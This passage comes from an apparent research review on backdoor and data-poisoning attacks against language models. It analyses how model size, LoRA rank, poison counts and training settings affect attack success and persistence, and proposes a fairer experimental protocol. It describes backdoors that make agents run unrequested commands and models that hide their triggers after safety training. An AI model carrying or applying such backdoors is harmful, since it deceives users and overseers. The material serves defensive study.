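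Its results within families are closer to Lelle's. In Qwen 2, mean ASR rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. It rose from 33.7% to 46.5% between the two Qwen 3 models, but by only about two points between the two Llama models. In Gemma 2, it fell slightly, from 38.4% at 2 billion parameters to 35.8% at 9 billion. Differences between families were often as large as these changes, which helps explain why size was such a poor predictor across the whole set. All of the increases were much smaller than the 83-point gap between Lelle's models.

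A moderate average can include attacks outside their transition zone. Each mean in *PoisonForge* combines 16 versions of the attack, and the most effective version reached between 57.1% and 91.5%, depending on the model. An average of 40% could combine some versions near saturation with others that barely worked, and neither kind would be sensitive to size. The dose also depends on how strong a signal each poisoned example carries. Examples that mentioned the chosen word five times roughly doubled ASR compared with examples that mentioned it once, so poison counts are comparable only when the signal is similarly strong.

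The main counterexample to a threshold that falls with model size comes from Tan and colleagues, whose 1- and 8-billion-parameter models both levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples. The pretraining experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* are less informative on this point because they tested no poison counts inside the transition zone.

Comparing ASR at saturation can easily fail to show whether model size matters. In *SilentCall*, for example, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to backdoor Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models worked as software agents, and the backdoor made them run an unrequested command alongside the legitimate ones. With the full set of poisoned examples, ASR was 99.6% for the smaller model and 99.7% for the larger, a difference of one conversation in 1,000. Without the trigger,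 the smaller model ran the command in three conversations out of 1,000 and the larger one in six. These counts are too small to show a difference either.

Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181, but only for the 4-billion-parameter model. None of its runs reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that threshold, ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with identical settings. The 8-billion-parameter model might need 300 examples or 1,500 and still reach the same ASR with the full set. Repeating the sweep on the larger model, with several runs at each count, would show whether its threshold differs.

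## Whether adapter rank explains the size effect

Lelle compared two Qwen 2.5 models at rank 16. The 7-billion-parameter model's adapter had more than twice as many trainable parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, so some of the larger model's greater susceptibility could come from its larger adapter. If so, the trend might differ at another rank or under full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit.

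### What a fixed rank holds constant

On a square matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, a rank-$r$ adapter trains $2rd$ numbers, compared with $d^2$ in the matrix itself. The trainable share is therefore

$$\frac{2rd}{d^2}=\frac{2r}{d}$$

The table applies this to the two Qwen models at rank 16. The last two rows cover the whole adapter, based on the models' published dimensions and the seven matrices per layer that Lelle adapted.

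| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,536 | 3,584 |
| Trainable parameters per square matrix | 49,152 | 114,688 |
| Share of that matrix | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Trainable parameters in the whole adapter | 18.5 million | 40.4 million |
| Share of the whole model | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Bowen and colleagues say that LoRA "approximately maintains the relative number of trainable parameters across models", and give this as one reason to expect similar results from full fine-tuning. But at a fixed rank, the relative number falls as models get wider. A rank-16 adapter for a square matrix has 2.1% as many parameters as the matrix in their smallest model, which has a width of 1,536, and 0.4% as many in their largest, which has a width of 8,192. Rank 16 was only the study's default, so the ratio could have been different if some models used another rank.

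A shrinking share of trainable parameters can't explain why larger models would be easier to backdoor. If a larger share made a backdoor easier to learn, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model should have needed more poisoned examples to reach an ASR of 50%, but it needed about a third as many. The absolute number of trainable parameters is a more plausible explanation, because it rises with model size. This would contradict Huang and colleagues' suggestion that having more parameters to adjust makes a backdoor harder to plant.

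### The same model at three ranks

Lelle tested the effect of rank on the 1.5-billion-parameter model by training adapters at ranks 8 and 32, with either 0 or 25 poisoned examples and three random seeds for each combination. With 25 poisoned examples, mean ASR was 52.8% at rank 8, with runs ranging from 51.7% to 55.0%, and 100% at rank 32. It was also 100% at rank 16 in the earlier experiments. Clean accuracy was about 96% at rank 8 and 95% at rank 32, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the ordinary task.

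According to the paper, the scaling constant $\alpha$ was 16 and only rank changed. If so, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. The rank-8 adapter had the largest multiplier and still learned the backdoor least well, so a small multiplier can't explain its low ASR.

Lelle concludes that rank 8 limits the adapter's capacity for the backdoor. But every run stopped after 200 steps, so the low rank may instead have slowed learning. In principle, even a rank-1 adapter can respond to one feature of the input, so eight directions could be enough for a single trigger if training lasted longer. Training the rank-8 adapters for more steps would help distinguish these explanations.

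This result makes it hard to generalise from a comparison at a single rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the two Qwen models tied at 100% ASR when both had rank 16. At rank 8, the smaller model's ASR would be 52.8%, and the larger model's might still be 100%. The same models and poison could then show a gap of 47 points or none, depending on the rank, which developers often choose to save memory. Nobody has run the larger model at rank 8, so the actual gap at that rank is unknown.

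A rough calculation suggests that adapter size explains only part of the difference between the two models. The smaller model reached about 50% ASR with 25 poisoned examples at rank 8, and would have needed about 18 at rank 16. Doubling the number of trainable parameters therefore reduced the poison needed by about a quarter. The larger model's adapter has 2.2 times as many trainable parameters, so by the same rule it should have needed about 13 poisoned examples, but it needed about 6. This estimate relies on a single poison count at rank 8 and assumes that parameters added by greater width reduce the poison needed as much as those added by higher rank.

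Limiting rank is also a weak defence when the attacker publishes the adapter, because the attacker chooses the rank. A developer who trains on someone else's data controls the rank, but the attacker may be able to make up for a lower rank by adding more poisoned examples.

### A theory of why rank should matter

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, but resists untargeted poisoning less well. In untargeted poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data to reduce the model's overall accuracy, without using a trigger.

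Their analysis starts from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input affects the output for another:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x)^{T}\,\nabla_\theta F(x')$$

Here $F(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta F(x)$ lists how strongly each trainable parameter affects that output. If the gradients for two inputs point in similar directions, a training step on one also changes the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, so Liang and colleagues can compare LoRA with full fine-tuning using only the kernel's values at the start of training.

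They first assume that the two networks differ in a single layer. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the lists of numbers that reach this layer from the two inputs. Under full fine-tuning, the layer adds $z^Tz'$ to the kernel. Under LoRA, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ initially have no effect and only $B$ contributes. The layer then adds $z^TA^TAz'$, and the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is

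$$z^T(A^TA-I)z'$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. Since $A$ has only $r$ rows, $A^TA$ can respond to at most $r$ independent directions in the layer's input. With LoRA's usual starting values, it multiplies each of those directions by about one third and all others by zero, whereas full fine-tuning multiplies every direction by one. In BERT-large, the language model used in most of the paper's experiments, layers are 1,024 numbers wide. A rank-8 adapter therefore starts with eight directions at a third of their full strength and ignores the other 1,016.

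#### From the kernel to an information measure

Liang and colleagues then connect the kernel to Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the parameters. The loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Fisher information has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each independent direction of change, and a larger eigenvalue means that the loss is more sensitive in that direction. The researchers summarise the eigenvalues in two ways. They call the first "information bits" and calculate it in their proof as half the sum of the eigenvalues. The second is the Rényi entropy of order $q$:

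$$H_q=\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_i\lambda_i^q$$

Their theorem states that neither measure is ever higher under LoRA than under full fine-tuning if the rank does not exceed the layer's width and $A$ starts with small enough values. They interpret lower measures to mean that training moves through a simpler, smoother space.

The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two attacks, so the researchers add an argument about gradients. A backdoor works best when learning the triggered response barely interferes with learning the ordinary task, which requires the gradients for clean and triggered inputs to point in nearly unrelated directions. LoRA leaves fewer directions available, so this separation is less likely. Flipped labels, however, do more damage when their gradients line up with those of clean examples. Fewer directions make that alignment more likely, so LoRA should be more vulnerable to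 label flipping.

#### How far the theory holds

The theory assumes very wide layers and a kernel that stays constant throughout training. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some language-model fine-tuning behaves approximately this way, and in an appendix they extend the result to adapters on every linear layer. But a backdoor may depend on changes that build up during training, which a kernel fixed at the start can't represent.

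The derivation also leaves out LoRA's multiplier $\alpha/r$, which was 2 in the main experiments (rank 8, $\alpha=16$). Including it would make LoRA's term in the kernel four times as large, raising the strength of the eight active directions from about 1/3 to 4/3, above the value for full fine-tuning. The other 1,016 directions would still have zero strength, but the theorem's condition would no longer hold for every possible input. The entropy proof also fails when $q$ is greater than 1, because the factor $1/(1-q)$ is then negative and reverses the inequality. The claim that LoRA's measures are always lower therefore fails, though neither problem refutes the idea that low rank restricts learning.

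The theory also explains little about model size. At a fixed rank, a wider layer has more directions that the adapter does not cover, so a simple extension of the theory would imply that larger models resist backdoors better under LoRA. Lelle found the reverse in the two Qwen models. A large pretrained model may already represent the trigger in a way that a few directions can use, which the width calculation does not account for.

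### Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and ran each experiment five times. Their main backdoor was meant to make the model choose one fixed label whenever the trigger appeared. On two tasks, accuracy on triggered inputs was up to 30% higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and on another the two methods performed similarly. When they instead flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small on film reviews and larger on two other tasks.

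They also tried four other backdoor attacks. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that the model still classified correctly, so higher numbers mean better resistance. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Backdoor attack on BERT-large | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 82.9 ± 6.8 | 89.1 ± 1.9 |
| Correctly labelled poison | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.3 |
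| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4 ± 0.1 | 53.1 ± 2.4 |
| Writing style as trigger | 75.3 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 1.8 |

LoRA did better in all four rows, but the gap was large relative to the variation between runs only for the writing-style attack. The attack through the instruction almost completely succeeded under both methods. Accuracy under that attack stayed just above 50% only because about half of the test inputs already had the label the attacker wanted.

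Varying the rank from 4 to 512 also gave results in the predicted direction. Higher ranks made BERT-large more vulnerable to backdoors but less vulnerable to flipped labels, and on film reviews the damage from flipped labels increased sharply below about rank 16. However, rank was not the only difference. The researchers tuned the learning rate for good performance from each method, using 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and 0.000003 for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. That is reasonable for ordinary use, but the tenfold difference could have affected how quickly the models learned the backdoor.

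The theory also predicts that smaller starting values of $A$ strengthen resistance to backdoors and weaken resistance to flipped labels. The first prediction held in the main experiments, but the starting values had little effect on flipped labels. The researchers suggest that this is because the real kernel changes during training. The failure of the second prediction weakens the case for their full explanation, even though the results on rank agree with it.

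#### Three attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model

In the experiment closest to current use, Liang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on instruction-following data with a 2% poisoning rate. The backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here the table gives ASR in percent, so lower numbers mean better resistance.

| Backdoor attack on LLaMA-3.2-3B | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
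|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.9 | 84.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 86.9 | 84.8 |

LoRA had a lower ASR each time, as the theory predicts, but the differences are only 6.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points. All six percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 99 test prompts. If the test had 99 prompts, the gaps are six, four and two prompts. Each difference would then have a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points if the results are independent, so none is clear evidence on its own. The paper gives no error bars for this experiment. The results are consistent with the theory but too imprecise to confirm it, and the attacks succeeded so often under both methods that LoRA offered little practical protection.

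The team left out an 8-billion-parameter Llama model because full fine-tuning wouldn't fit in the memory of a single graphics card. The experiment therefore can't show whether LoRA's advantage grows or shrinks with model size.

### Sentiment steering at 7 billion parameters

Yan and colleagues also made a comparison at a single size, when they steered Alpaca 7B toward negative sentiment on three topics. The attack was weaker with LoRA on all three. With LoRA, poisoning raised the share of negative answers by 31.5 points instead of 44.5 for Joe Biden, by 58 instead of 66 for OpenAI, and by only 3.5 instead of 22 for abortion. The 3.5-point rise could easily be due to chance. They suggest that answers about abortion are harder to change because the topic appears so often in the pretraining text. LoRA may weaken an attack most when the poison has to overcome such well-established associations.

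These figures don't isolate the effect of rank, because the settings for LoRA and full fine-tuning came from different code repositories. For full fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues used Alpaca's official training script, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

Adapter size could also help explain why sentiment steering under LoRA grew stronger in the larger models. LLaMA-65B is twice as wide as LLaMA-7B and has 2.5 times as many layers, so at the same rank its adapter has about five times as many trainable parameters. If the smaller adapter limited how well LLaMA-7B learned the backdoor, adapter size could account for some of the apparent effect of model size.

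### Why a LoRA trend may not apply to full fine-tuning

A size trend measured with LoRA applies to full fine-tuning only if the gap between the two methods stays about the same at every model size. Let $L$ be the ASR with LoRA, $F$ the ASR with full fine-tuning, and $g=F-L$ the gap. Then

$$F_{\text{large}}-F_{\text{small}}=(L_{\text{large}}-L_{\text{small}})+(g_{\text{large}}-g_{\text{small}})$$

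A study that uses only LoRA measures the first term on the right. Comparing the methods at one model size gives one value of $g$, which can't show whether the gap changes with size.

With LoRA, sentiment steering about Joe Biden increased by 8.5 points between 7 and 65 billion parameters, but full fine-tuning had already saturated the attack at 7 billion. For this attack, the LoRA trend would probably overstate the trend under full fine-tuning at the same poison count.

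Even the sign of $g$ varies between studies. It was positive for Yan and colleagues and in most of the comparisons by Liang and colleagues, but strongly negative in *PoisonForge*, where LoRA's mean ASR was about nine times that of full fine-tuning. We therefore can't assume that a size trend found with LoRA holds under full fine-tuning without testing it directly. Larger models may still be easier to backdoor under full fine-tuning, as they were when Wan and colleagues planted mislabelled texts in Tk-Instruct's training data.

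### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary model size and adapter rank together. The two Qwen models would be a good starting point, because Lelle has already measured both at rank 16 and lists rank tests on the larger model as future work. The table shows three ways to match the two models' adapters.

| What stays equal | Rank for the 1.5-billion model | Rank for the 7-billion model |
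|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | 16 |
| Number of trainable parameters, approximately | 16 | 7 |
| Trainable share of a square matrix, approximately | 16 | 37 |

For each combination, researchers would vary the poison count and find where ASR passes 50%, with several training runs at each count. If the larger model at rank 7 still needed only about 6 poisoned examples, adapter size could not explain its greater susceptibility. If it needed about 18, like the smaller model at rank 16, adapter size could account for the whole difference. A result in between would mean both adapter size and model size matter.

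The experiment should then continue to higher ranks, such as 64 and 128, and include full fine-tuning of both models. At some rank, the number of poisoned examples needed may stop falling. If the gap between the models persists above that rank and is similar under full fine-tuning, researchers could attribute it to the models themselves with much more confidence. If the gap closes as rank rises, the trend at rank 16 would mostly reflect a limit the adapter placed on the smaller model. Adding a third model size would show whether the effect of rank changes steadily as models grow.

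## What a fair comparison of model sizes must hold fixed

Matching the adapters removes only one difference between a small model and a large one. The two may also have had different training settings, behaved differently before the attack, or come from different developers. Any of these differences can create or hide a size trend, and so can chance if a study has only a few training runs.

### Training settings

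Yan and colleagues fully fine-tuned Alpaca 7B for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, and Alpaca 13B for five epochs at 0.00001. With 52,002 examples in batches of 128, the smaller model took about 1,200 training steps and the larger about 2,000. The larger model was trained on each poisoned example five times instead of three, which should have helped the attack. But its learning rate was so much lower that the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate was about a sixth less than for the smaller model, so it is hard to say which model the settings favoured.

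A modest change in training would matter more for the attack that inserted a line of code than for sentiment steering, which had probably saturated. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the code attack began to work at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and levelled off at 2%. The size comparison used 1%, where the attack's success was still rising steeply. The code attack was also the one that worked less well on the larger model, and slightly slower learning could produce that result without any effect of size.

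Training every model with the same settings is simpler but not necessarily fair. Bowen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of four for all their models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A learning rate that suits the smallest model may be too high or too low for the largest, and the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo showed that backdoors are sensitive to the learning rate.

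A better approach is to tune the learning rate for each model on clean data, as an honest developer would, without looking at the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers can then repeat part of the experiment with the same learning rate for every model. If the size trend appears in both experiments, the learning rate is unlikely to be the cause.

### Behaviour before the attack

Suppose a small model complies with 30% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards, while a large one goes from 5% to 35%. The poisoned fine-tuning changed the large model more, by 30 points instead of 20, even though the small model's higher final rate makes it look more vulnerable. This is why Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

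The subtraction does not remove the effect of the ordinary training examples. Fine-tuning on harmless text can by itself weaken a model's safety training. Bowen and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on book passages with no poison, and OpenAI's automated checks blocked three of the four resulting models. This is weak evidence because the checks were inconsistent, passing GPT-4o once and blocking it once. But if training on book passages weakens refusals more in larger models, the learned score will rise with size even when the poison has no effect.

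A control model removes this problem. Let $S_0$ be a model's score before fine-tuning, $S_c$ its score after fine-tuning on clean data, and $S_p$ its score after fine-tuning on poisoned data. The effect of the poison alone is

$$(S_p-S_0)-(S_c-S_0)=S_p-S_c$$

Comparing a poisoned model with one fine-tuned on clean data cancels out the score from before fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues made this comparison in their LoRA experiments. Bowen and colleagues could have done so, because they also trained every model at a poisoning rate of 0%, but their main measure is change from the model before fine-tuning. Their regression gives each poisoning rate its own level, which accounts for the average effect of the book passages but not for an effect that grows with model size.

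### Model family

Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the same recipe and 25 poisoned examples, and the backdoor was less reliable in the Llama model. Model size could explain the difference, but so could adapter size. The Llama model has 16 layers and the Qwen model has 28, so at rank 16 the Llama adapter has about 11.3 million trainable parameters and the Qwen adapter 18.5 million, based on the models' published dimensions.

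The two models also learned different backdoors from the same trigger, a short technical citation. The Qwen model responded mainly to the name of the document series, and new citations from that series set off the backdoor 92% of the time. In the two Llama runs where the attack worked best, the same citations set it off only 21% and 26% of the time. Those models responded to the first word of the trigger, an ordinary English word. Phrases that began with it set off the backdoor 84% and 90% of the time, even when the rest was nonsense. This difference does not show up in an ASR measured with the exact trigger.

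Comparing models across families can reverse a trend. If one family's models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had ASRs of 60% and 70%, and another's with 8 and 70 billion had 30% and 40%, the larger model would be more vulnerable in both families, yet a line fitted through all four points would slope downwards. The series terms in the regression by Bowen and colleagues prevent this mistake.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) make a looser comparison in *Pick Your Poison*. They backdoored Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, with two poisoned examples, and remark that this small number fits earlier findings that larger models need less poison. However, they also used two examples for the same backdoor in the 360-million-parameter SmolLM. The best randomly chosen pair reached an ASR of 46% on Kimi-K2.5 and about 45% on SmolLM. Kimi-K2.5 had ten times as much clean data to dilute the poison,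 which might mean that it learned more from each example. But the two models also differ in family and training method, so we can't tell from these results what size contributed.

Comparing models within one family doesn't remove every confound. A developer may train the smallest model on less text, distil it from a larger one, or give it different safety training. Distillation is one suggested reason for the unusual trend in Gemma 2. Series terms in a regression can't separate these differences from size, because the differences change with size. Researchers can avoid the problem by training every size from scratch on the same text, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did, but this is expensive for large models. The practical alternative is to test many families, so that one developer's choices don't decide the result.

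### Poison count and poisoning rate

Bowen and colleagues tested whether the size trend depends on how much of the data is poisoned. They added a term to their regression that multiplies size by poisoning rate:

$$\text{learned score}=a_{\text{series}}+\beta_1\log N+\beta_2\log q+\beta_3\log N\log q$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $q$ is the poisoning rate. The slope with size is now $\beta_1+\beta_3\log q$, so it can vary with the poisoning rate. As the poisoning rate falls, the size trend weakens if $\beta_3$ is positive and strengthens if it is negative. The table gives $\beta_3$ after each epoch, with its p-value in brackets.

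| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.074 (0.001) | 0.027 (0.131) | 0.005 (0.780) | 0.000 (0.992) | 0.003 (0.889) |
| Sentiment steering | 0.048 (0.018) | −0.059 (0.077) | −0.076 (0.010) | −0.075 (0.010) | −0.064 (0.024) |
| Code backdoor | 0.013 (0.661) | 0.004 (0.885) | 0.011 (0.608) | 0.007 (0.705) | 0.009 (0.597) |

Five of the fifteen estimates are statistically significant, but some are positive and others negative. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the size trend does not generally depend on the poisoning rate. They call the analysis exploratory and warn against reading too much into it, since they tested no poisoning rate between zero and 0.5%.

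An S-shaped learning curve may explain the change of sign in sentiment steering. After one epoch, most models have learned little, and extra poison widens the gap between faster and slower learners. After several epochs, the models with the most poison may be close to their ceiling, so the gap between sizes is widest where poison is scarce. After five epochs, the estimated slope is 0.089 higher at a poisoning rate of 0.5% than at 2% if the team used natural logarithms, or 0.039 higher if it used base-10 logarithms. The average slope for sentiment steering was only 0.040.

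This test can't show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples matters, because every training set had 5,000 examples and the two always rose together. Separating them requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples the same.

Muhamed and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B using LoRA. When they kept the same few poisoned examples but doubled the clean data, ASR fell to 0%. This seems to conflict with the finding that attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. But the researchers had deliberately used the fewest poisoned examples that gave a noticeable ASR, so the attacks were probably in the transition zone, where a little dilution can greatly reduce ASR.

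The result also depended on how the model was trained. The 0% ASR came from full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. Developers normally train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. With mini-batches and the same doubled data, individual runs reached an ASR of up to 71%. A size comparison based on full-batch training could therefore make a model look completely resistant when ordinary training would leave it vulnerable.

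Some clean examples also dilute poison far more than others. Yan and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 0.5%, or about 260 examples, and added ordinary answers to questions about Joe Biden. Without these, the poisoned model gave negative answers 44.5% of the time. Adding 260 cut this to 21.5%, and adding 520 cut it to 13.0%. The original dataset mentioned Biden in only seven instructions, so almost everything the model learned about him in fine-tuning came from the poison. Two studies can therefore have the same poison count and poisoning rate but differ in how much clean data contradicts the backdoor.

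### Which examples carry the poison

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and ASR still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. The 80% came from a deliberate search, so the range overstates the variation from choosing examples at random. Random sets still varied widely, though. For a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, the average ASR of random sets was 4% and the highest of 1,500 was 39%.

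These experiments used full-batch training, so the order of the data could not have caused the variation. This supports Lelle's suspicion that some examples implant a backdoor more effectively than others.

A comparison of model sizes should not use poisoned examples selected by testing them on one of the models. Muhamed and colleagues took sets of examples that worked well on LLaMA-3-8B and tried them on nine other models. These sets beat random ones on six of the nine models for two backdoors, but on only four for the third. Examples chosen on one model may therefore give that model an unfairly high ASR. Drawing several sets at random and using the same sets at every size avoids this bias.

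### How many training runs a comparison needs

An ASR has two main sources of error. One is the choice of test prompts. With $m$ prompts and a true ASR of $a$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

With Lelle's 60 prompts and an ASR of 50%, the standard error from the limited number of prompts is 6.5 points. Variation between training runs can add a much larger error. Lelle's three runs of Qwen 2.5 7B with 5 poisoned examples had ASRs from 3.3% to 58.3%. The reported standard deviation is 24.7 points, so the average of the three runs has a standard error of $24.7/\sqrt{3}$, or about 14 points. Using 600 prompts instead of 60 would cut the first error to 2 points but would not reduce the variation between runs.

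The spread between runs determines how many runs a study needs. Suppose that two models really differ by $\delta$ points and that the runs of each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of 20 points and a standard deviation of 24.7,

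$$n=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 24.7^2}{20^2}\approx 24$$

Even this may be too low. With the usual small-sample correction, the standard deviation of the three runs is about 29 points, so each model would need 33 runs. Three runs per model would reliably detect only differences of more than about 55 points.

Fine-tuning both model sizes on the same poisoned examples can reduce the number of runs needed. If a set of examples that works well on one model also tends to work well on the other, part of the variation cancels when researchers subtract one model's result from the other's. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, 12 pairs would give the same precision as 24 separate runs per model. Lelle's seeds also changed the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the real correlation might be lower.

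Comparing thresholds takes far fewer runs than comparing ASR at a fixed number of poisoned examples, because on curves as steep as Lelle's, an error of 14 points shifts either model's threshold by less than one example. Three runs per count are therefore enough to show that the two thresholds differ, but too few to measure the gap in ASR at 5 examples.

### Why many results can amount to few

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models at five poisoning rates, which gives 120 results per dataset after each epoch. These results are not independent, because a model that is unusually susceptible will probably score high at every non-zero poisoning rate. An ordinary regression would treat those scores as independent observations, so its standard error would be too small.

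If each model contributes $m$ results with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the standard estimate of the effective number of independent results is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five results per model and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 4.2, so 120 results carry about as much information on model size as 29 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors deal with this by allowing results in the same group, or cluster, to be related, but researchers have to decide what counts as a cluster. Bowen and colleagues say in their text that they clustered by model, which gives 24 clusters. But in the captions of their tables for the size trend and the poisoning-rate test, they say they clustered by model series, which gives only eight.

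This method estimates the error from the variation between clusters, and with only eight clusters that estimate is unreliable and often too low. A common partial correction is to calculate the p-value from a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters. This distribution has thicker tails than the normal distribution, so the same estimate gives a larger p-value.

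This correction raises the p-value for sentiment steering after five epochs from 0.022 to just over 0.05, for harmful answers from 0.001 to about 0.015, and for the code backdoor from 0.129 to about 0.17. If the team clustered by model, the correction hardly matters, and the sentiment result stays significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. The discrepancy between text and captions therefore affects how firmly the study supports a size trend in sentiment steering, but not its conclusion about harmful answers.

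### A protocol for comparing sizes

The following design would address most of these problems for a single backdoor.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Models | Eight families with three sizes each |
| Adapter | Rank 16 for all models; in two families, also ranks that equalise the number of trainable parameters |
| Learning rate | The best of five for each model on clean validation data |
| Clean data | The same 5,000 examples for every model, with a fixed number on the trigger's topic |
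| Poison counts | 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 |
| Poisoned examples | Random sets, the same ones at every size |
| Training runs | One at each count, then ten at each of three counts near the threshold |
| Test prompts | 600 with the trigger and 600 without |
| Outcome | The poison count at which ASR reaches half of its achievable rise |

The first run at each count locates the transition zone, which shows where the remaining 30 runs are most useful. Each model then needs 37 runs, plus five to choose a learning rate, or 1,008 for all 24 models. The extra ranks add about 250. For one family, a check with twice the clean data and another with a shared learning rate add about 110 each. The total is close to 1,500 runs, about as many as Muhamed and colleagues used for one backdoor on one 8-billion-parameter model, although their training sets were much smaller.

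Researchers could then fit the thresholds with a short regression:

$$\log T=a_{\text{family}}+\gamma\log N$$

Here $T$ is the threshold. A negative $\gamma$ means larger models need fewer poisoned examples, a positive $\gamma$ means they need more, and zero means size makes no difference. Since there would still be only eight families, researchers should report each family's slope alongside the average, and decide before seeing the results how to handle a family whose slope has the opposite sign from the average.

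The thresholds for Lelle's two Qwen models, 18.4 and 6.2 poisoned examples, would give a $\gamma$ of about −0.7. At that rate, each doubling of model size would cut the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by almost 40%.

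## Whether backdoors in larger models are harder to remove or detect

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the next round of training removes it or a simple scan detects it. Larger models would therefore pose a greater risk than smaller ones if their backdoors were harder to remove or detect, even if they learned them no faster.

The best-known evidence that larger models keep backdoors longer comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train the model to stop it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger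 better, which made the model look safer than it was. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models tested. But those models are now old, and the researchers trained whole models, so the result doesn't show how size affects backdoors planted with adapters.

### Clean fine-tuning at three sizes

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied what happens when users download a poisoned model and fine-tune it on clean data. They planted backdoors that made three small models refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained each model on clean film reviews, the task whose data had been poisoned, and afterwards on programming and maths problems mixed with more clean reviews. In the main experiments, they updated all of the models' weights.

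The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, at release and after the training on clean reviews.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 0.5B | LLaMA3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 100 → 70 | 87 → 4 | 46 → 0 |
| Trigger optimised for immediate success | 100 → 91 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 4 |
| Direct editing of the weights | 69 → 48 | 49 → 53 | 53 → 54 |
| Trigger optimised to persist | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

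In the top two rows, the larger models lost more of the backdoor, the opposite of the *Sleeper Agents* result. Either of two other differences between the models could have caused this. The simple backdoor was already weaker in the larger models at release, and the triggers differed in length (3 tokens for the smallest model, 15 for the LLaMA model and 10 for the largest).

The other results show no consistent trend with model size. After the programming and maths training, the trigger optimised for immediate success had an ASR of 15% in the smallest model, 29% in the middle one and 17% in the largest. Weight editing became less effective only in the smallest model, and the ASR of the attack designed to persist stayed too close to 100% to show a size effect. The largest model is also only three times the size of the smallest.

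The design of the attack mattered much more. Cui and colleagues measured how closely the training updates for the backdoor matched the direction of those for the clean task, with 1 meaning identical directions. The similarity was 0.20 for the simple trigger and 0.60 for the one designed to persist. Training on clean data can reinforce a backdoor when the two sets of updates are similar and gradually remove it when they conflict.

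### Retraining models to refuse

Li and colleagues also tested whether renewed safety training could remove the BackdoorUnalign backdoor, which makes models give harmful answers. They trained each poisoned model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests, which they call realignment. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with before and after realignment. "Assistant" marks models that already had safety training before the attack.

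| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 |
| Llama 3B, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 |
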